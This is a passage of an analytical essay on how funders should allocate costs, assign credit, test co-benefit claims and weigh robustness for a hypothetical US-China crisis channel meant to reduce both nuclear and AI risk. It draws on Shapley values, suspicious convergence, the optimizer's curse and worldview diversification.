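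By mid-1945 the agency's 16 multipurpose dams had cost $563 million. About $217 million of this paid for things that each served only one purpose, which left $346 million of joint costs. The agency estimated what separate systems for navigation, flood control and power would have cost, subtracted what it had already spent on each purpose alone, and divided the joint costs in proportion to the remainders. After rounding, it assigned 30% to navigation, 30% to flood control and 40% to power. The agency had looked at more than a dozen methods and acknowledged that all of them involved judgement.

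The exact percentage mattered less than the dispute over it suggests. If half of the joint costs had been assigned to power, its share of the total cost would have risen from 47% to 54%. A 1954 agreement between federal agencies accepted the TVA's method, the separable-costs method, and a third based on use of the facilities, according to the US Army Corps of Engineers pamphlet *EP 1165-2-1*.

The funders of a crisis channel have the same opportunity. An AI fund could describe the staff and secure lines as nuclear infrastructure, count only the cost of a few AI exercises as its own, and report a very low cost for its share of the benefit.

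Dividing costs by size or use can drive partners away. *Cost Allocation in Water Resources Development* (Young, Okada and Hashimoto, 1980) compares seven methods of dividing the cost of a proposed shared water supply among 18 Swedish municipalities, combined into six groups. Division by population would have charged the group around Malmö 34.2 million kronor, though it could have supplied itself for 20.8 million.

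The more sophisticated methods had problems too. Under separable costs–remaining benefits, three neighbouring groups paid a total of 29.8 million kronor for water that they could have supplied together for 27.3 million. Under the Shapley value, the same three overpaid by 0.4 million. Two funds need only check that neither pays more than it would alone, but three or more should also check whether any subset of them could pay less by leaving.

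The separable-costs method has another fault. Young and colleagues found that an increase in the total cost can reduce one participant's bill. Funders should therefore agree in advance who pays for an overrun.

### Sempere's case for Shapley values

The cost-sharing methods divide a project's cost after everyone has agreed to build it. Nuño Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, goes further and argues that altruists should choose projects by their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact.

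In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. If both try to maximise their counterfactual impact, they choose the joint project, because each can claim 15 units instead of 10. But the separate projects would have produced 20 units in total. With Shapley credit, each gets 7.5 from the joint project and 10 from a separate one, so they choose the separate projects.

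The example shows a real danger, but a more careful counterfactual calculation would have given the right answer. Alice's claim to 15 units depends on Bob's money doing nothing if she refuses. If he would instead fund his own project, joining him reduces the total from 20 to 15, so her counterfactual impact is −5 compared with funding her own.

Sempere's argument is stronger when applied to responsibility. Suppose ten people each release the same dangerous AI model, and the first release does all the damage. None of them makes a difference, because the other nine would have released it anyway. Under the Shapley value, each is responsible for a tenth of the harm, which seems much fairer than holding nobody responsible.

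### Three objections

The most serious objection is that choosing by Shapley value can make the world worse. Suppose Bob has already paid $1,000 towards the joint project and can't get it back. Alice can complete that project and produce 15 units, or fund her own project and produce 10. If she compares her 7.5 units of Shapley credit for the joint project with the 10 from her own, she funds her own, which produces 5 fewer units and wastes Bob's money.

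Toby Ord raised this objection in reply to Sempere and suggested addressing it by including only people whose decisions are still open. Bob's payment is then taken as given, which leaves Alice as the only party. Her Shapley value for completing the project equals her counterfactual impact of 15.

Sempere worries that this rewards whoever commits first. Bob could pay into a favourite cause early, knowing that Alice will feel obliged to finish funding it. Donors can also have a reason to hide their plans. In 2014 a donor told the charity evaluator GiveWell about a plan to give $1 million to a charity that GiveWell thought could use $6 million in total. If GiveWell took the gift into account, it would recommend $1 million less from other donors, and the charity would still end up with about $6 million. If the donor had kept quiet, the charity would have received about $7 million.

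Manheim adds that a large funder never really moves last, because other funders will respond to its choices next year. He is right that a fund should count those responses, and it may sometimes refuse to finish a project so that nobody expects a rescue next time. But it should refuse because of the effect on later decisions, not because its share of the credit would be smaller.

Shapley credit can also attract too many participants. A commenter on Manheim's essay imagined three groups, each with a 50% chance of success, and valued a success at 8 and each attempt's cost at 2. The expected net benefit is 2 whether one or two groups take part. Adding the third raises the expected benefit by 1 but costs 2, so the net benefit falls to 1. Yet each group's Shapley value is still one third when all three take part, so all three will join if they do so whenever that value is positive.

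Vasco Grilo replied that a positive value only shows that joining is better than doing nothing, and that funders would compare joining with their other options. That comparison helps when there is something better to fund, but it doesn't make the third attempt worth its cost. Manheim later accepted that Shapley values were the wrong tool, but he still thought that telling people to improve their counterfactual calculations avoids the question of how they should cooperate.

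Another objection is that the answer depends on who counts as a party. If the AI fund is two legal entities and the project needs both, there are three essential parties with 4.7 units each, and the AI side's credit rises from 7 to 9.3 even though no one has done anything differently. If the fund remains one party but the US and Chinese governments also count, as they reasonably might for a crisis channel, each of the four parties gets 3.5 units.

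In Sempere's example, a hypothetical Indian state vaccinates 3 million people, and a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that bring in another 500,000. If the state counts as one party, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations at $0.40 each. If the state's work requires ten separate agencies, the charity gets credit for about 45,000 at $2.20 each. The charity does the same work in both cases and is still cheaper than the agencies, but its apparent cost per vaccination is more than five times higher in the second.

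Funders can reduce the problem by agreeing on a list of parties before they know the result. Young and colleagues grouped the Swedish municipalities by geography, existing pipelines and past cooperation, but warned that the grouping could affect what each one paid. Any such list is a convention, so a fund that uses Shapley credit should publish its list and avoid comparing its cost per unit with that of a fund that used a different list.

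The third objection is that credit can go to parties with other goals. If a careless driver sends a bus over a cliff and Superman carries the passengers safely to their destination sooner than the bus would have, the driver gets half the credit, because the early arrival required both of them. Similarly, a ministry that built a hotline only for prestige could get half the credit when somebody else's training programme defuses a crisis.

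Sempere came to accept that some parties should be left out, and suggested counting only those with similar goals or those whose decisions might change. This excludes the bus driver, but it also gives the remaining parties credit for what the excluded ones contributed. Two funds that leave out both governments will therefore divide the whole value of the channel between themselves. They should say that they are dividing the value *added by the funding*, given what the governments did.

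The nuclear and AI funds don't fully share a goal either, since one counts 6 of the 14 units and the other counts the remaining 8. They can add the two benefits if they agree on a common unit, such as lost future value. If they don't, the Shapley value has no single total to divide, but the funds can still bargain over the cost.

### What the two funds should do

Each fund should base its decision on its marginal effect, which requires estimating what the others will do if it refuses, including how they would spend their money. In the 14-unit example, if the project requires both funds and the nuclear fund refuses, the two funds spend their $10 million elsewhere and produce 10 units. The nuclear fund's net impact is therefore 4 units. If there is a 50% chance that a third donor would replace it, and that donor's money would do equally well elsewhere, its expected net impact is 2 units. Each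 fund should estimate the effect of its whole grant, because half a crisis channel may be worth nothing.

A fund that counts only its own mission and its own money will reach a different answer. The nuclear fund would pay $4 million for a benefit it values at 6, so it would refuse if it thought the chance of another funder replacing it was above one third. If several funds reason this way, each may wait for another to pay.

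The funds should agree on their shares of the cost before anyone commits money. They can start by dividing the surplus equally, check that no fund would do better by leaving, and decide who pays if the project runs over budget. If one fund has already spent money it can't recover, the other should still base its decision on what its own grant would change.

**Funders should publish one total.** Suppose the two funds split the cost of the invented channel programme in the same way, with the nuclear fund paying $4 million and the AI fund $6 million. If each reports the full 0.67 basis points, the nuclear fund appears to have paid $6 million per basis point and the AI fund $9 million, when the true cost was $15 million per basis point. Anyone who adds the two reports will conclude that $10 million bought 1.34 basis points.

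Both funds should instead report the same estimate of 0.67 basis points for $10 million, and what each fund paid. A fund with good evidence that the programme would have collapsed without it can say so, but shouldn't present the whole benefit as its share. If its board wants a separate figure, the fund can report a Shapley share of 0.335 basis points, or a share in proportion to its payment, and name the rule it used.

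## Test whether the second benefit makes a weak programme look strong

A funder can count every benefit once, divide the credit fairly, and still pay for a weak programme. People seeking money for a project choose which benefits to look for, and may keep looking until one makes the project seem worth funding. This risk is greatest when the second benefit is large and hard to check, as with the channel programme, which depends on its AI link for most of its value.

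### Why one programme is rarely best for two goals

In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Lewis (2016) imagines Oliver, who says that giving to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. His friend Eleanor replies that she mainly cares about human welfare. Oliver then tells her that giving to the opera is the best way to improve human welfare too.

It is very unlikely that both claims are true, and Oliver has a stake in them because he loves opera. A *suspicious convergence* is an unlikely claim like his, that what is best for one goal is also best for another, made by someone with a stake in it.

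Lewis's argument is mostly statistical. Suppose we score 100 programmes on nuclear risk and again on AI risk. The chance that the same programme comes top of both is 1 in 100 if the two sets of scores are unrelated, and 100% if they match perfectly. Most real pairs of goals are somewhere in between, which Lewis calls weak convergence. For example, fast runners tend to throw further than average.

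With weak convergence, the best programme for one goal will probably do well on the other but probably won't be the best. Suppose both sets of scores follow a bell curve, with a correlation of 0.5. The best of 100 programmes on nuclear risk will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above average. Its expected AI score is half that, or 1.25 standard deviations above average. About one programme in ten scores higher than that on AI risk, so several of the others are probably better AI programmes.

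Chance is enough to separate the two winners in this example, because many things affect a programme's AI score besides whatever makes it good for nuclear risk. Trade-offs separate them further. Time an elite runner spends training to run is time not spent on throwing, and crisis channel staff who spend a week practising for a collision at sea can't use that week to practise for an escaped AI system.

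Lewis gives three conditions that make a shared winner more likely:

- **There are few options.** With only two programmes to choose from, even unrelated goals will pick the same one half the time.
- **The goals are closely related.** The best runner over 100 metres could easily be the best over 200, but it would be astonishing if they also threw the discus furthest.
- **A few options are far better than the rest.** An option with an enormous lead on one goal needs less luck to win on the other, because it has fewer close rivals.

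American and Chinese officials may have only a handful of ways to talk to each other in a crisis, so one channel could be the best of them for both risks. But a funder can also pay for better warning systems or tests of AI models, and the claim that the channel is best for both risks among all these options needs much stronger evidence.

### When a new goal leaves old choices unchanged

Comparing people's choices before and after they adopt a new goal can reveal bias. Suppose a nuclear-security funder becomes convinced that AI is the greater danger. It would probably drop some grants, add others and redesign a few. If it keeps the same list and adds a paragraph about AI to each grant, it is probably defending grants it had already chosen.

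Lewis thinks this is common among people who try to do good by careful reasoning. Some supporters of charities for animals or the global poor accept that the far future matters most, then conclude that their existing charity is also the best way to improve it. They argue that direct work on the far future is speculative, but they seldom check whether their own charity's effects on the far future are more speculative still. Even within their own cause, they usually recommend the same charities as before, although the ones that do most for the far future are unlikely to be the ones that do most good today. Lewis admits he has made this kind of argument for work on global poverty himself.

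A biased claim can still be true. Oliver's love of opera should make Eleanor trust his case for it less, but she should still listen, since he may know things about opera that she doesn't. To distinguish expertise from bias, Lewis suggests comparing people who studied the two subjects in different orders. If nuclear specialists who later study AI recommend crisis channels, while AI specialists who later study nuclear war do not, one of the groups is probably biased, though the comparison doesn't show which.

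People can also make a one-sided case innocently, because someone asked them for it. The head of Giving What We Can, an organisation associated with work on global poverty, commented under the essay that people often ask her to defend poverty as the most important cause, although she is deeply uncertain which cause is. A funder who asks a nuclear expert to make the best case for a hotline's effect on AI should expect a one-sided answer.

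### "Good for both" is a much weaker claim

The argument applies to claims that something is *best* for two goals. Lewis does not object to the claim that veganism is best for animals, generally better for the environment and health, and worse for taste, but he is suspicious of the claim that it is best for all four. He also expects the best work in one cause to be fairly good for other causes, which gives people in different fields a reason to support one another.

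A programme can be the best overall without being the best at either goal. Accusing its supporters of suspicious convergence would then be a mistake, unless they also claimed that it beat every specialist project at that project's own goal.

Some critics think people give Lewis's essay far too much weight. They say that good effects often come together, as when treating children for worms also seems to help their education. Their strongest argument is that when all direct work on a goal is speculative, a programme with a proven record on other goals might be a better bet. This would apply to AI if nobody can tell which AI projects succeed.

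Lewis partly agrees. In a note, he says an indirect measure can be the better guide when direct estimates are poor enough. This is a reasonable defence of a well-tested health programme, but it gives little support to a crisis channel, whose effect on nuclear war is also unproven.

Statistical reasoning about typical programmes gives a funder a reason to examine the AI link closely, but it can't replace evidence about a particular programme. If the evidence supports the link, the funder should use the resulting estimate, even if it is surprising.

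### A test from climate and clean air

Climate change and air pollution are a good test because both come largely from burning fossil fuels, so the same measure might be the best way to reduce both.

The World Economic Forum's *The best ways to reduce air pollution and tackle climate change together* (2020) describes a study of more than 20 measures to find which helped with both problems. It explains that lower-sulphur diesel greatly improves health but has little or no effect on the climate. Fitting scrubbers to a coal-fired power plant, or converting it to gas, reduces the fine particles people breathe, but the plant still emits carbon dioxide. An online comparison puts the gain from replacing coal with gas at 15-fold for air pollution and twofold for emissions. It gives no source for those figures, so the direction of the difference is better supported than its size.

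Chemistry explains part of the gap. Vital Strategies' *Prioritizing Evidence Gaps Air Pollution and Health Impacts of Climate Action* notes that burning fuel produces a mixture of pollutants, some of which warm the planet and some of which cool it. Sulphur pollution damages lungs but also forms particles that reflect sunlight, so removing it improves health but can slightly increase warming.

But the same researchers found that phasing out coal and similar fuels for power was the most effective action for health and climate together. Boston College, whose staff helped to write the study, lists electric vehicles and preventing crop burning among the other leading joint measures. This is evidence against treating every measure that does well on both goals as suspicious. However, the ranking combines the two goals, so a health ministry can't use it to judge whether closing a coal plant would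 save more lives per dollar than cleaner diesel.

A newer UN-backed study strongly supports joint action, estimating that 25 measures would return about $15 for every dollar spent (Global Issues, *Coordinated action on clean air and climate change can net $15*, 2026). Without the value of longer and healthier lives, the return is still about $4. Simon Dietz, one of the study's chairs, says that modelling climate and air pollution together produced larger returns than modelling either alone. That supports planning for both goals, but a package of 25 measures can include some that mostly help the climate and others that mostly help health.

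Experience with other environmental projects is less encouraging. Hegwood, Langendorf and Burgess observe in *Why win-wins are rare in complex environmental management* that models often predict gains for every goal, but reviews of actual cases find relatively few such outcomes. They prove mathematically that complexity makes these outcomes rarer. For example, if half of all projects meet each of four unrelated requirements, only one project in 16 will meet all four.

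Funders may be partly why people promise so many win–win outcomes. McShane et al. (2011) warn that politicians and donors dislike hearing about losses, which can lead conservationists to offer them optimistic "win–win" scenarios. Applicants for nuclear and AI grants are likely to feel the same pressure. The two risks also have no link as direct as a shared chimney, so there is less reason to expect the same programme to be best for both.

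### Compare the programme with specialists

The table shows five invented programmes that cost the same amount. The scores measure lost future value on a single scale, so it makes sense to add them. (They are not estimates for the channel programme.)

| Programme | Nuclear benefit | AI benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| D | 2 | 8 | 10 |
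| E | 1 | 12 | 13 |

Programme C reduces both risks, but it ties for the lowest total benefit. Splitting the money equally between A and E would also beat it on each risk, with 5.5 points of nuclear benefit and 6.5 of AI benefit, provided half the money does half as much good. A funder who compares C only with A, or only with E, could miss this, because each does worse than C on one of the risks.

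If C scored 8 on both risks, its total of 16 would be the highest, even though A would still be better for nuclear risk and E for AI risk. No split between A and E would match C on both. C would be the best choice for a funder who gave the nuclear score between about 36% and 78% of the weight. If C scored 6 on both, it would be the best choice only if that weight were very close to 55%.

A compromise tends to be the best option when a programme can add a second benefit without giving up much of the first. CIRES, a research institute at the University of Colorado, gives the example of an Australian shrimp fishery that fitted its nets with devices to let turtles escape. The fishery lost a little of its catch but greatly reduced the harm to other animals. Similarly, a hotline that already has translators and secure equipment might add an AI exercise cheaply.

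*Quantifying the "manager's intuition" about tradeoffs* reports that 77% of the two-goal trade-off curves it examined bend outwards, the shape that favours a compromise. The curve for the five programmes in the table bends inwards, which favours specialists. To find out which shape applies, a funder can score the best nuclear project, the best AI project and a split between them. Someone unsure how to weigh the two risks may also prefer a compromise because it is robust, but that is a separate argument from saying it has the highest total.

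### Tinbergen's rule

The economist Jan Tinbergen is known for the rule that a government with several independent policy targets needs at least as many independent instruments. If it uses a single instrument for two targets, it can increase the effect on both but can't change the ratio between the two effects.

Suppose that each $1 million spent on one programme produces 2 points of nuclear benefit and 1 point of AI benefit, and the funder wants 10 nuclear points and 12 AI points. Spending $5 million reaches the nuclear target but produces only 5 AI points. Reaching the AI target takes $12 million and produces 24 nuclear points, 14 more than the funder wanted. If a second programme produces 1 nuclear point and 2 AI points per $1 million, its different mix of benefits lets the funder meet both targets exactly for about $7.3 million, with about $2.7 million going to the first programme and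 $4.7 million to the second.

A comment under Lewis's essay applies the same idea to foreign aid. The commenter argues that donors might do better to fund electricity that reduces poverty, even if it comes from gas, and pay separately to protect forests, than to look for projects that do both.

Not all of the commenter's figures support this. In one trial, paying Ugandan farmers to conserve forest, which also gives them income, avoided emissions at $0.46 per ton of carbon dioxide. The average cost of preventing deforestation in Brazil was $13 per ton. One trial isn't fairly comparable with a national average, but the Ugandan result suggests that a project with two benefits can sometimes provide one of them very cheaply.

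Tinbergen's rule is about meeting separate targets. A funder who converts both risks into lost future value has only one target, the total, and may reach it with one programme. The rule applies more directly to a government that has promised to bring nuclear risk and AI risk each below a certain level.

### Why the largest co-benefit is probably too large

Honest estimates can also make a weak programme look strong. Suppose the staff of a crisis channel consider five possible co-benefits: fewer AI catastrophes, pandemics, cyber-attacks, satellite collisions and trade disputes. None of the effects is real, but each estimate contains random error with the same standard deviation. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, the largest of the five estimates will average 1.16 standard deviations above zero.

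If the staff include only the largest estimate in their application, the funder sees a substantial benefit where none exists. With a standard deviation of 0.5 basis points, also invented, the largest estimate would average 0.58 basis points, nearly as much as the channel programme's invented AI benefit of 0.60.

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this problem the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. It affects anyone who estimates the value of several options and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reproduces their results for up to ten options of equal true value, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives the approximate figure for 30 options.

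| Number of options | Average overestimate of the chosen one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | About 2 |

The proof is short, and it works even when the options differ in value.

1. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is really best.
2. If the estimates are unbiased, the second of those is correct on average.
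3. The option that is really best is worth at least as much as the chosen one.

On average, therefore, the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and usually higher.

Real differences between the options reduce the overestimate, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. If three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler fixed in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

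Choosing the largest estimate also adds less exaggeration when the estimates share errors. If all five co-benefits depend on the same guess about whether Chinese officials will answer the phone, a mistake in that guess raises or lowers all five estimates together, though the guess may still be far too optimistic.

The problem can occur twice in a single grant, first when staff choose the most impressive co-benefit and again when the funder chooses the most impressive programme. Uncertainty makes it worse. The Dartmouth (2017) describes a study that found people are more likely to overestimate the option they choose when they are less sure what their options are worth.

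Experts make the same kind of mistake. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined 55 papers on using data to make decisions in *Management Science*, the journal that had published Smith and Winkler's warning. All but two evaluated the recommended policy in a way that tends to exaggerate its benefit.

### How to shrink an estimate

The solution Smith and Winkler propose is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, which is what the analyst would have expected before seeing it. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow bell curves, then:

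**adjusted estimate = prior mean + *k* × (estimate − prior mean)**

***k* = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)**

The variance is the standard deviation squared. A precise estimate has a *k* close to 1 and hardly moves, while a very noisy one has a *k* close to 0 and ends up near the prior.

Suppose an analyst expects a typical programme of the channel's size to save 0.10 basis points by reducing AI risk, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The estimate for the channel is 0.60, with an error of 0.5. (The prior and the error are invented, like the estimate.) Then *k* is 0.0625 ÷ 0.3125, or 0.2, and the adjusted AI benefit is 0.20. Adding the nuclear part of 0.08 gives a total of about 0.28 basis points, at $36 million per basis point instead of $15 million.

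Shrinking the estimates can also change which programme looks best. With the same prior, a rival AI project with an estimate of 0.40 but an error of 0.1 would shrink to about 0.36 and overtake the channel's AI benefit. If every estimate has the same prior and error, shrinking lowers the high scores but doesn't change the ranking.

The prior is hard to choose. Ben-Haim asks where analysts are supposed to get the probabilities, and for a crisis channel there is no record of past effects on AI catastrophe. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) shows that a wrong prior leaves some of the bias in place. Analysts can partly remedy this by using the average estimate across all the candidates as well as their own expectation.

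A funder can at least write down the prior before reading the application, then try a more generous and a less generous one. It should also ask whether the applicants have already reduced their estimate for the same reason, because reducing it again would count the doubt twice.

### Four checks before funding

If a programme would be worth funding for one benefit alone, the second benefit can't be what makes it look worthwhile. The channel costs $125 million per basis point on its nuclear benefit alone, which is over the $50 million limit, but only about $17 million on its original AI estimate alone. It is therefore an AI programme for most practical purposes, and AI specialists should review it even though its designers work on military crises. A programme that failed on each benefit separately could still be worth funding, but both benefits would then need solid evidence.

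**Did the staff name the second benefit before they needed the money?** An old strategy paper that predicts an effect on AI risk is better evidence than a paragraph written after an AI funder announces a call for proposals. A benefit discovered late may still be real, since hotlines between nuclear powers long predate concern about AI. The funder should ask how many other co-benefits the staff considered and what they estimated for each. If they considered 20, the funder should greatly reduce the estimate for the one in the application.

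**Has the funder counted co-benefits for every programme?** Suppose a nuclear committee scores the five programmes in the table on nuclear benefit only. Programme C comes third, with 5 points. If the committee then adds AI benefits only for C, C rises to 10 and ties with A for first place. If it adds them for every programme, C ties for last. The funder should search equally hard for co-benefits in every programme, because otherwise the programme with the most persistent advocates will have the longest list.

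**Would the design change if the second benefit were the real aim?** If the channel's main purpose were to reduce AI risk, its staff would probably include AI engineers as well as naval officers. They would spend much of their time agreeing on which AI incidents to report, and their exercises would involve the companies that build the systems. If the applicants would change nothing, they should explain why a channel designed for ships and missiles is also the right one for AI. If they would change a lot, the funder should ask them to cost the new design and compare it with the original.

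## Decide how much robustness and diversification should count

A funder can check every claim about a crisis channel and still not know how dangerous AI is. Supporters of dual-benefit measures give two arguments for funding them despite this uncertainty. The robustness argument is that such a measure does well whichever risk proves serious. The diversification argument is that it spreads a funder's bets, much as buying shares in several companies does for an investor.

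The arguments from robustness and diversification are persuasive when the alternative is a single specialist programme. But a funder who wants to cover both risks can also split the money equally between a nuclear programme and an AI programme. A dual-benefit measure deserves credit for robustness or diversification only if it does better than that split.

### Four ways to spend one budget

The table gives invented results for four uses of the same budget, in units of lost future value prevented. These results are separate from the channel programme's 0.67 basis points, and they assume that half the money does half as much good.

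| Choice | If AI risk is large | If AI risk is small | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI programme | 10 | 0.1 | 5.05 |
| Dual-benefit measure | 6 | 0.9 | 3.45 |
| Even split | 5.5 | 0.55 | 3.03 |

The dual-benefit measure does better than the even split in both cases, so it is the better choice whatever their odds. An uneven split doesn't help much, because to match the measure's 6 units the funder would have to give the AI programme about 56% of the money, and would then get only 0.5 units if AI risk turned out to be small.

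However, the AI programme has by far the highest expected value at even odds, and it stays ahead as long as AI risk has more than a one-in-six chance (about 17%) of being large. The dual-benefit measure is best when that chance is between about 2% and 17%, and the nuclear programme is best when it is below about 2%.

Someone who maximises expected value will therefore object to any extra credit for robustness. The 3.45 already includes the 0.9 units that the measure delivers if AI risk is small, so adding a bonus because the measure "works either way" counts that benefit twice.

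### Regret, and why scaling matters

People who distrust the probability estimates often compare options by *regret*, which is how much less a choice delivers than the best choice would have in the same circumstances. If AI risk is large, the dual-benefit measure delivers 6 units and the best option delivers 10, so the measure's regret is 4. A cautious funder can pick the option whose largest regret is smallest, the one with the best guaranteed result, or the one that always achieves a decent share of what was possible.

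| Choice | Largest regret | Guaranteed result | Smallest share of the best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | 9 | **1** | 10% |
| AI programme | **0.9** | 0.1 | 10% |
| Dual-benefit measure | 4 | 0.9 | **60%** |
| Even split | 4.5 | 0.55 | 55% |

These are all reasonable ways to be cautious, but each leads to a different choice. The AI programme has the smallest maximum regret because missing 0.9 units when AI risk is small is a much smaller loss than missing 4 units when it is large. A funder who can mix programmes can lower the largest regret from 0.9 to 0.75 by giving three sixteenths of the money to the dual-benefit measure and the rest to the AI programme. That is a reason to make a small grant to the dual-benefit measure, but not to spend the whole budget on it.

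The dual-benefit measure ranks first only in the last column, which scales each result to the best one available in the same case. This scaling makes 1 unit in a world with small AI risk count as much as 10 units in a world with large AI risk.

Scaling the results has a big effect on the decision. At even odds, the dual-benefit measure averages 75% of the best result and the other three choices average 55%. A funder would get the same ranking from the unscaled results by putting the chance of large AI risk at 1 in 11, so a funder who says the odds are even and then scales the results is acting as if AI risk were probably small.

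### When scaling is justified

Scaling is hard to defend if the two worldviews disagree only about facts, because both columns measure the same thing. A basis point of the future is worth the same whether a funder has underestimated or overestimated AI risk.

Scaling each worldview's results to its own best option is easier to defend if the worldviews have different values. Suppose one board member counts only people alive now, while another cares mostly about the long-term future. They have no agreed exchange rate between a life saved today and a fraction of the future, so nobody can say that 10 of one member's units are worth more than 1 of the other's. Scaling gives both members an equal say.

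The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has considered two ways to divide its money among worldviews. It can model them as agents with different goals who trade with one another, or as beliefs about facts, each weighted by its probability in an expected-value calculation. Real worldviews usually combine goals with beliefs about facts. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), co-founder Holden Karnofsky says that uncertainty about facts, morality and method can be very hard to separate.

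His argument for treating worldviews as people starts with an agreement they might make before knowing who will control the money. Each could promise that, if they end up with far more than the others, they will fund everyone's favourite cause until extra money achieves much less. Whoever gets the money loses perhaps half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, but everyone else is much better off. Since none of them knows who that will be, they all have good reason to accept.

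A similar argument can favour a dual-benefit measure. Suppose two board members with different values each control half the budget, and the two columns of results show how each member scores the choices. If each funds their own favourite, the result is the even split, which they score at 5.5 and 0.55. If they pool their money to fund the dual-benefit measure, their scores rise to 6 and 0.9.

They could also bargain over the exact mixture. The standard Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two members' gains over what they would get without a deal. Here it gives about 84% of the money to the dual-benefit measure and 16% to the AI programme, for scores of about 6.6 and 0.78. Bargaining is a much better argument for the measure than robustness alone, but it requires two parties with different values, so it doesn't apply to a single funder who is only unsure how dangerous AI is.

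The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built a tool for comparing such methods. Users of its Moral Parliament Tool give seats to moral worldviews in proportion to how plausible they find each one, then choose how the members divide money among charitable projects. Rethink Priorities tested it with a parliament modelled on a 2019 survey of people in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible:

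- Maximising expected choiceworthiness, which averages each project's scores across the worldviews, put the money into shrimp welfare and AI.
- Ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare.
- Approval voting spread the money across projects and causes.
- Letting each worldview spend its own share spread it most widely, with or without bargaining.

The parliament was the same each time, so the differences come entirely from the choice of method. The size of a project's effect can also change the result. When Rethink Priorities made an imaginary fund for public awareness of existential threats ten times as effective, expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining came to favour it, but approval voting didn't. A funder who says that a parliament of worldviews supports a crisis channel should therefore name the voting rule and try at least one other.

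### If nobody can state the odds

Another reply to the expected-value argument is that the odds are too poorly grounded to use, a problem researchers call *deep uncertainty*. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* claims that this uncertainty applies to the chance of nuclear war, its consequences, and what would reduce the risk. Even total nuclear disarmament might make the world more dangerous if governments replaced their nuclear weapons with biological ones. Britain and France lost interest in biological weapons as their nuclear capabilities grew, so giving up nuclear weapons could conceivably revive that interest.

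Robust decision making is a set of tools for such problems, developed by Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. Analysts test each plan against many possible futures to find the conditions in which it fails. They can then apply *robust satisficing*, which means choosing the plan that gives a good-enough result in the widest range of futures.

In the invented example, suppose 0.8 units is good enough. The nuclear programme and the dual-benefit measure pass in both cases, while the AI programme and the even split pass only if AI risk is large. If the standard rises to 0.95, only the nuclear programme passes in both cases. If it falls to 0.5, the even split joins the nuclear programme and the dual-benefit measure in passing both. The funder therefore has to defend a choice of standard instead of an estimate of the odds.

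*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) raises two challenges to robust satisficing. The first is that it may depend on unstated probabilities. If an analyst lists nine versions of a future with large AI risk and one with small AI risk, the AI programme passes the 0.8 test in nine of the ten futures. Counting futures this way makes sense only if they are about equally likely.

They also ask why anyone should settle for a good-enough option when another rule could allow for robustness and still look for the best one. At a standard of 0.8, the nuclear programme and the dual-benefit measure both pass in every scenario, so the good-enough rule gives no reason to choose between them. But the dual-benefit measure does six times as much good as the nuclear programme if AI risk is large, and only a tenth less if it is small.

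A simpler approach is to find the probability of large AI risk at which the decision changes, which here is one in six. If all committee members think the probability is well above that, they can choose the AI programme without agreeing on a number. If their estimates range from 5% to 40%, the choice is harder. At 5%, choosing the AI programme over the dual-benefit measure loses 0.56 units on average, while at 40%, choosing the dual-benefit measure loses 1.12. A committee that can't narrow the range therefore still has some reason to prefer the AI programme, unless most of its members' estimates are near 5%.

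Deep uncertainty also affects the results. The 6 units for the dual-benefit measure depend on a mechanism that nobody has tested, so a funder who rejects the odds as a guess should be equally suspicious of that figure.

### Diminishing returns favour the split

Someone who maximises expected value may still have a reason to diversify, because the first few grants in a field usually do more good than later ones. Karnofsky guesses that, in fields such as AI risk, giving ten times as much money might accomplish only about twice as much.

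On that assumption, suppose a funder has ten equal sums and ten causes, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. Putting everything into the best cause produces 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while giving one sum to each cause produces 5 + 9 = 14.

Diminishing returns are a reason to diversify only if the causes are fairly close in value. Karnofsky compares spending on farm animals with spending on malaria. Someone who values a year of a chicken's life as much as a year of a human's would conclude from his figures that campaigns for caged hens do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as malaria spending, while someone who thinks chickens don't matter would conclude that they do no good. When the gap is that large, diminishing returns have little effect on the choice.

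In the invented example, diminishing returns remove the dual-benefit measure's advantage over the even split. If multiplying a programme's budget by ten always doubles its benefit, halving the budget cuts the benefit by only about 19%. The split then delivers 8.9 units if AI risk is large and 0.89 if it is small, which is 89% of the best single programme's result in both cases. The dual-benefit measure achieves 60% if AI risk is large and 90% if it is small.

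At even odds, giving about 91% of the money to the AI programme and 9% to the nuclear one maximises expected value. This yields 5.4 units, compared with 5.05 for the AI programme alone and 4.9 for an even split. Funders should do this calculation explicitly, since people tend to spread money too evenly when they allocate by instinct.

Karnofsky was writing about fields that receive tens of millions of dollars a year. A single $10 million programme may show the opposite pattern, because a half-funded crisis channel may be worth nothing. If programmes need a minimum amount of money to work, splitting the budget between two could cause both to fail, which again favours the dual-benefit measure. Before relying on either pattern, a funder should ask each applicant what they would do with half the money.

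Some of Karnofsky's other reasons for worldview diversification apply only to large organisations. If their staff learn several fields, they can change direction later if one cause turns out to matter most, and can advise donors with different views. He doesn't recommend it to someone giving $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

### One programme's benefits usually fail together

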